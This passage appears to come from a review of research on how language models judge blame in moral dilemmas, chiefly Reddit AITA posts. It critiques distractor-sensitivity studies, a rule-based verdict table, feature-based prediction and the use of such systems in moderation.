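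Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, left the post unchanged and put an unrelated story before the instructions. The stories were pleasant (such as a quiet breakfast), neutral (such as brushing out a hairdo after a party) or unpleasant (such as a foul-smelling drunk at a station). They used 30 stories with 250 AITA posts and measured how much the probability of each verdict changed. The table gives the average absolute change for NTA, in percentage points.

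| Model | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9 | 21.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 11.9 |

These figures measure changes in the probability of a verdict, not how often the verdict changes. If the probability of NTA falls from 90% to 70%, NTA is still the most likely answer. A fall from 55% to 35% is also 20 points, but it would usually change the verdict.

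For Qwen and Gemma, the neutral story had nearly as much effect as the emotional ones. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from putting any irrelevant text before the task. Unpleasant stories made Qwen more likely to clear the narrator, whereas pleasant ones had that effect on Gemma. GPT-4.1 was much steadier after pleasant and neutral stories. Its average shift was larger after unpleasant stories, but not statistically significant.

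The other three models have only three or four billion parameters, and Shaw and colleagues warn that the effects may not carry over to larger ones. Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant context, using short scenarios with an obviously better choice. The instruction did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama slightly more sensitive with unpleasant stories.

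## Does scoring the parts of blame separately work better?

A model that returns only a verdict or a harm score gives Mara nothing specific to dispute. If its output showed that it had classified the injury as intentional, she could point to the sentence about checking the door frame. This is the main attraction of rating harm, intention, duty, excuse and repair separately and then combining the ratings by a stated rule. Such a rule can also let an excuse cancel the blame for a severe harm, which a weighted sum can't do. It is less clear whether the verdicts themselves improve.

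### A verdict from a decision table

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole*, built an unusually explicit system of this kind for AITA. GPT-5.1 goes through the readers' comments on a post and records what each one implies about the narrator on four yes-or-no points: whether the narrator caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates each comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 for justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and freedom from bias. These ratings decide how much the comment counts:

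weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

Each weight therefore lies between 2 and 50. The solver Z3 then finds the set of four answers that contradicts the least total weight of comments. Solvers like Z3 are useful when answers constrain one another, for instance under a rule that an apology implies empathy. But Munir and colleagues add no such rules, so Z3 in effect takes a separate weighted vote on each point, and adding up the weights by hand would give the same answers.

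The four answers go into a decision table:

| Unjustified harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | NTA |
| Yes | Yes | Either | YTA |
| Yes | No | Yes | NAH |
| Yes | No | No | ESH |

Suppose that Mara posts the story of the accident and gets three comments. One careful commenter points out that she checked the frame and took her brother straight to hospital. That comment has a weight of 45 on harm and intent and 40 on empathy and apology. Two angry commenters accuse her of doing it on purpose and not caring, and each of their comments has a weight of only 6 on harm and intent and 4 on empathy and apology. All three commenters agree that there was harm. Intent gets 12 in favour and 45 against, and empathy gets 40 in favour and 8 against, so the verdict is NAH. If every comment had counted equally, the two angry ones would have outnumbered the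 careful one on intent, and the verdict would have been YTA.

If the answer on empathy had been no and she hadn't apologised, the verdict would have been ESH, which also blames her brother, although he only reached for his phone. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their system assesses only the narrator and uses ESH as a stand-in for negligence.

### The 62% and the 86%

Munir and colleagues tested the system on 600 divided posts, each with at least 50 comments. They measured division by the entropy of the verdicts, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of comments giving verdict i. They multiplied H by the share of comments that said NTA or YTA and kept posts that scored above 0.9. A thread with only those two verdicts qualifies if the more common one makes up no more than about 68% of comments.

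The system's verdict differed from the highest-scoring comment's in 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%. The paper describes this as overturning the majority, but in a divided thread the top comment may well express a minority view. Some disagreement is also expected, because if readers split evenly between two verdicts, two verdicts drawn at random would differ half the time. The rate would probably be much lower on posts where nearly everyone agrees.

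Most of the changes went from NTA to YTA. Munir and colleagues suggest that better-argued comments notice what narrators leave out, and that their system resists the influence of early upvotes. Both are plausible, but the design could make verdicts stricter even if every comment were equally well argued. Here are three invented comments of equal weight:

| | Unjustified harm | Intent | Empathy | Verdict by the table |
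|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commenter | Yes | Yes | No | YTA |
| Second commenter | Yes | No | Yes | NAH |
| Third commenter | No | Yes | No | NTA |
| Vote on each point | Yes | Yes | No | YTA |

Two of the three commenters would clear the narrator, but the system blames her because each point against her has a majority. Panels of judges face the same choice between voting on each issue and voting on the outcome. *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers on language models' moral competence, points out that different ways of aggregating judgements give different results and that there is no agreed way to choose among them. A stricter verdict may therefore come from the voting procedure rather than from better reasoning.

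The 86% comes from a human check of 50 posts, in which the reviewers agreed with the system on 43. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. If the system also departed from the top comment on 62% of these posts, the reviewers could have agreed with the top comment on at most 26 of the 50. That would be good evidence that the system came closer than the top comment to these reviewers' own judgements.

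However, the reviewers may not have judged independently of the system. They didn't know Reddit's verdict or the system's four answers, but the paper doesn't say whether they knew the system's verdict. If they did, they may have accepted it as reasonable even when they would have given a different one. The paper also mentions three independent reviewers but lists having only one review per post as a limitation, so it doesn't measure how much reviewers agreed. A larger group judging the posts without seeing any verdict would show whether the system judges better than the forum or just applies a standard that a few reviewers share.

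### What the table leaves out

The table's first rule clears anyone who caused no unjustified harm. It would clear a man whose wife never discovers his lie to her. It would also clear Mara if she slammed the door on purpose but her brother snatched his hand away. But commenters who disapproved of the lie might call it harmful, and GPT-5.1 would then record harm. The word "unjustified" causes a similar problem, because the model has to decide whether a justification succeeds before it can answer a question that looks purely factual.

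The table has no entry for duty or foresight either. Peter, who drove home drunk and hit a girl, didn't intend to hurt her. If he apologised, the table would return NAH, the same verdict as for Mara's accident. An apology can help repair a relationship, but it doesn't make his driving less reckless.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors and harm involving AI systems, uses a better list of questions. Participants judge whether each party causally contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. These questions closely follow Malle and colleagues' path model, and the answers to the last two would count against Peter. Participants answer separately for the victim, the company that deployed the system, and its user, so the answers show who did what.

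Munir and colleagues misdescribe why their system changed one verdict, and readers can spot the error only because the system, unlike an ordinary classifier, follows a stated rule. In this example, a narrator called someone a creep and slammed a door. Many comments excused this because the narrator's sister had been intrusive, but some better-argued ones stressed that the person confronted was autistic. The system changed the verdict from NTA to YTA, which the paper attributes to avoidable harm with too little empathy and repair. Under the table, however, avoidable but unintended harm without repair gives ESH. YTA requires intent, so the system must have classified the harm as intended.

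### Whether separate features improve prediction

The clearest comparison is about whether people think breaking a rule is acceptable, not how much they blame the person who breaks it. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) used 148 scenarios from a benchmark introduced in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). The scenarios involve jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property, or cannonballing into a pool beside a children's art tent. In one, a child breaks the pool rule to escape a bee.

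Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a judgement directly, and then had it rate features such as whether the splash would ruin the art and how badly the child needed to jump. A regression or a formula from moral psychology turned these ratings into a prediction. In the property cases, for example, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's house, and the formula is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost of repair)))

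People should find the damage more acceptable the more the offer exceeds β times the cost of repair. The parameter γ controls how sharply their judgements change. The last column of the table below gives the average gap between the predicted and actual probability that people would accept the act.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges directly | 83.2% | 84.3% | 0.29 |
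| GPT-4 chooses and rates features, then regression | 83.6% | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates features from psychology, then regression | 84.3% | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates features from psychology, then formulas where available | 84.3% | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People rate features from psychology, then the theory-based model | 88.3% | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Scoring features separately barely changed how often the predicted verdict was right. GPT-4's F1 varied by about four points with the wording of the prompt, so a gain of one point means little. But the features cut the average error by about two-thirds, which matters to users who want to know how divided people would be. Some of that improvement may come from calibration, since the regressions were fitted to human judgements and GPT-4's direct answers were not. A fairer test would also use a regression to predict human judgements from GPT-4's direct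 answers.

In a second experiment, about fishermen deciding whether to use a powerful new hook, GPT-4 alone was right half the time, with an average error of 0.44. When GPT-4 only estimated the consequences and a formula turned those estimates into a verdict, every verdict was right and the average error fell to 0.13. Using people's own estimates in the formula reduced the error to 0.06. GPT-4's estimates matched the consequences the experimenters had specified, but people's estimates differed from them in ways that affected their judgements. A system that estimates the consequences correctly can therefore predict human judgements slightly less well than one that uses people's own estimates.

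Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, report a larger gain. They collected judgements of blame, support or neutrality from 101 people on 300 scenarios about killing, lying, stealing and illegal protest. Three open models matched the majority about 30% of the time when asked directly, and about 60% when the researchers used them to extract features and learned the features' weights from the human data. But guessing among three answers would score 33%, so the direct prompts were a very weak baseline. One of the models, Llama-8B, scored between 41% and 64% depending on the prompt. The doubling is therefore at least as much evidence of poor prompts as of a benefit from separate features.

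Another way to divide the judgement is by moral theory. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models score summaries of 42,501 AITA dilemmas for acceptability under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. They then gave more weight to the more reliable models. But they estimated reliability from the models' own scores and measured success against the models' consensus, so the method can make models agree with one another without bringing them closer to human judgements.

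### Evidence for and against the narrator

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) took a finer-grained approach, dividing the story itself into pieces of evidence. It used 100 AITA posts, 86 labelled NTA and 14 YTA. A language model split the posts into items, with a median of eight per post, and tagged each item as favouring the narrator, counting against them, or neutral. The model separated actions from explanations, so "I said no because I had an early meeting" becomes two items. The table shows the tags at each stage of the story.

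| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA posts: for the narrator | 29% | 41% | 31% |
| YTA posts: against the narrator | 26% | 47% | 54% |
| NTA posts: for the narrator | 54% | 66% | 55% |
| NTA posts: against the narrator | 4% | 18% | 30% |

Even in posts where readers blamed the narrator, about a third of the items were favourable. A simple count could wrongly clear some of these narrators, because one serious act can outweigh several good excuses. The model also rated each item's importance from 1 to 5, but weighting the items would only partly help, because the model tagged each one as if a judge knew nothing else. "I shut the door" and "his hand was on the frame" may both look neutral alone, but together with "I saw it" they describe a deliberate injury.

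Samanta and colleagues used the items, without adding them up, to test how seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) changed their verdicts as the story unfolded. The models were more inclined to clear the narrator when they replied as an adviser in a conversation than when they received the same facts passively. This bias was strongest early on. Larger models reduced it as evidence against the narrator arrived, while smaller ones tended to stay biased. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because there were only 14 YTA posts, but the pattern is a good reason not to give a firm verdict before the user has finished the story.

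Tagging also depends on noticing the important facts. Commenters have already picked these out for Munir and colleagues' system, but a system judging a new post would have to find them itself. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability by asking members of the public and six models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they needed to know. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which were human.

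On 12 published vignettes, four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none did worse. Such vignettes make those features easier to identify because, as Kilov and colleagues note, the writers leave out clutter and use words like "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake. In a second experiment with 12 new stories that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded language, three models did significantly worse than the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 log-odds above the human answers to 0.35 below them, meaning that raters would choose its answer over a human one about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

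The reversal suggests that tidy test cases can mislead, but it doesn't establish that these models notice less than ordinary people do. Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each story with each model's first answer. They also changed the stories and most of the raters' nationalities along with the level of clutter. Raters agreed only moderately. On average, 73% sided with the majority in each comparison, while eight raters tossing coins would give about 64%. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either their training doesn't help with the task or the raters didn't recognise its benefits.

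### Using the scores

A developer who wants to predict blame should validate the system against ratings of blame, not toxicity labels or the top comment on AITA. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a suitable label. Annotators rate how much blame a named person deserves for an outcome (none, low, medium or high), after considering intention, knowledge, voluntariness, obligation and excuses. They rate responsibility separately. Unlike the share of readers who answer YTA, the blame rating records how much each annotator blames the person. But the instructions tell annotators which facts to consider, so a system built on the same list has an advantage. A developer should also test the system on ratings from people who received only the story and the question.

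Besides any total, a report should give each party's rating on each dimension, the rule that combines the ratings, and how much human raters disagreed. Totals can hide large differences. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models tested on the MoReBench benchmark met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning. Someone choosing a model to advise managers on misconduct would need to know the lower figure, which an average of the two would hide.

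Separate ratings are also useful in moral advice, because they let the adviser explain what the answer depends on. Mara's adviser could tell her that she seems blameless if she checked the frame, but not if she saw the hand. If she hasn't said which is true, it should ask. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference answer, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge models by whether their verdicts fall within a reasonable range, rest on adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases. That suits advice on questions on which reasonable people disagree, though someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

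In moderation, the most serious mistake would be to punish a victim for describing abuse. Munir and colleagues checked GPT-5.1's reading of 400 comments and found a similar error in 7% of them, where the model incorrectly attributed conduct to the narrator. If a comment says "he hurt you on purpose" and the model records that the narrator intended harm, it has labelled the victim as the offender. When many comments are combined, an occasional error of this kind usually won't change the result, but a moderation tool that reads a single post has no other comments to correct it.

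A worked example from Morlat and colleagues may contain the same mistake. The scenario reads "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The extracted features include "Armed attacker", although the sentence mentions no weapon except the farmer's and no attack except the shooting. If the label refers to the stranger, the software mislabelled the man who was shot as the aggressor. It predicted that people would support the farmer, and most participants did, so a check of the verdict alone would have counted this as a success.

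Moderators need to establish who did what to whom before they act against an author. Developers can test whether a classifier confuses these roles by rewriting each account from the other party's point of view and checking that the same person remains at fault. A classifier that always assigns blame to the narrator is unsafe to use on reports of abuse, however well its total scores agree with human ratings.
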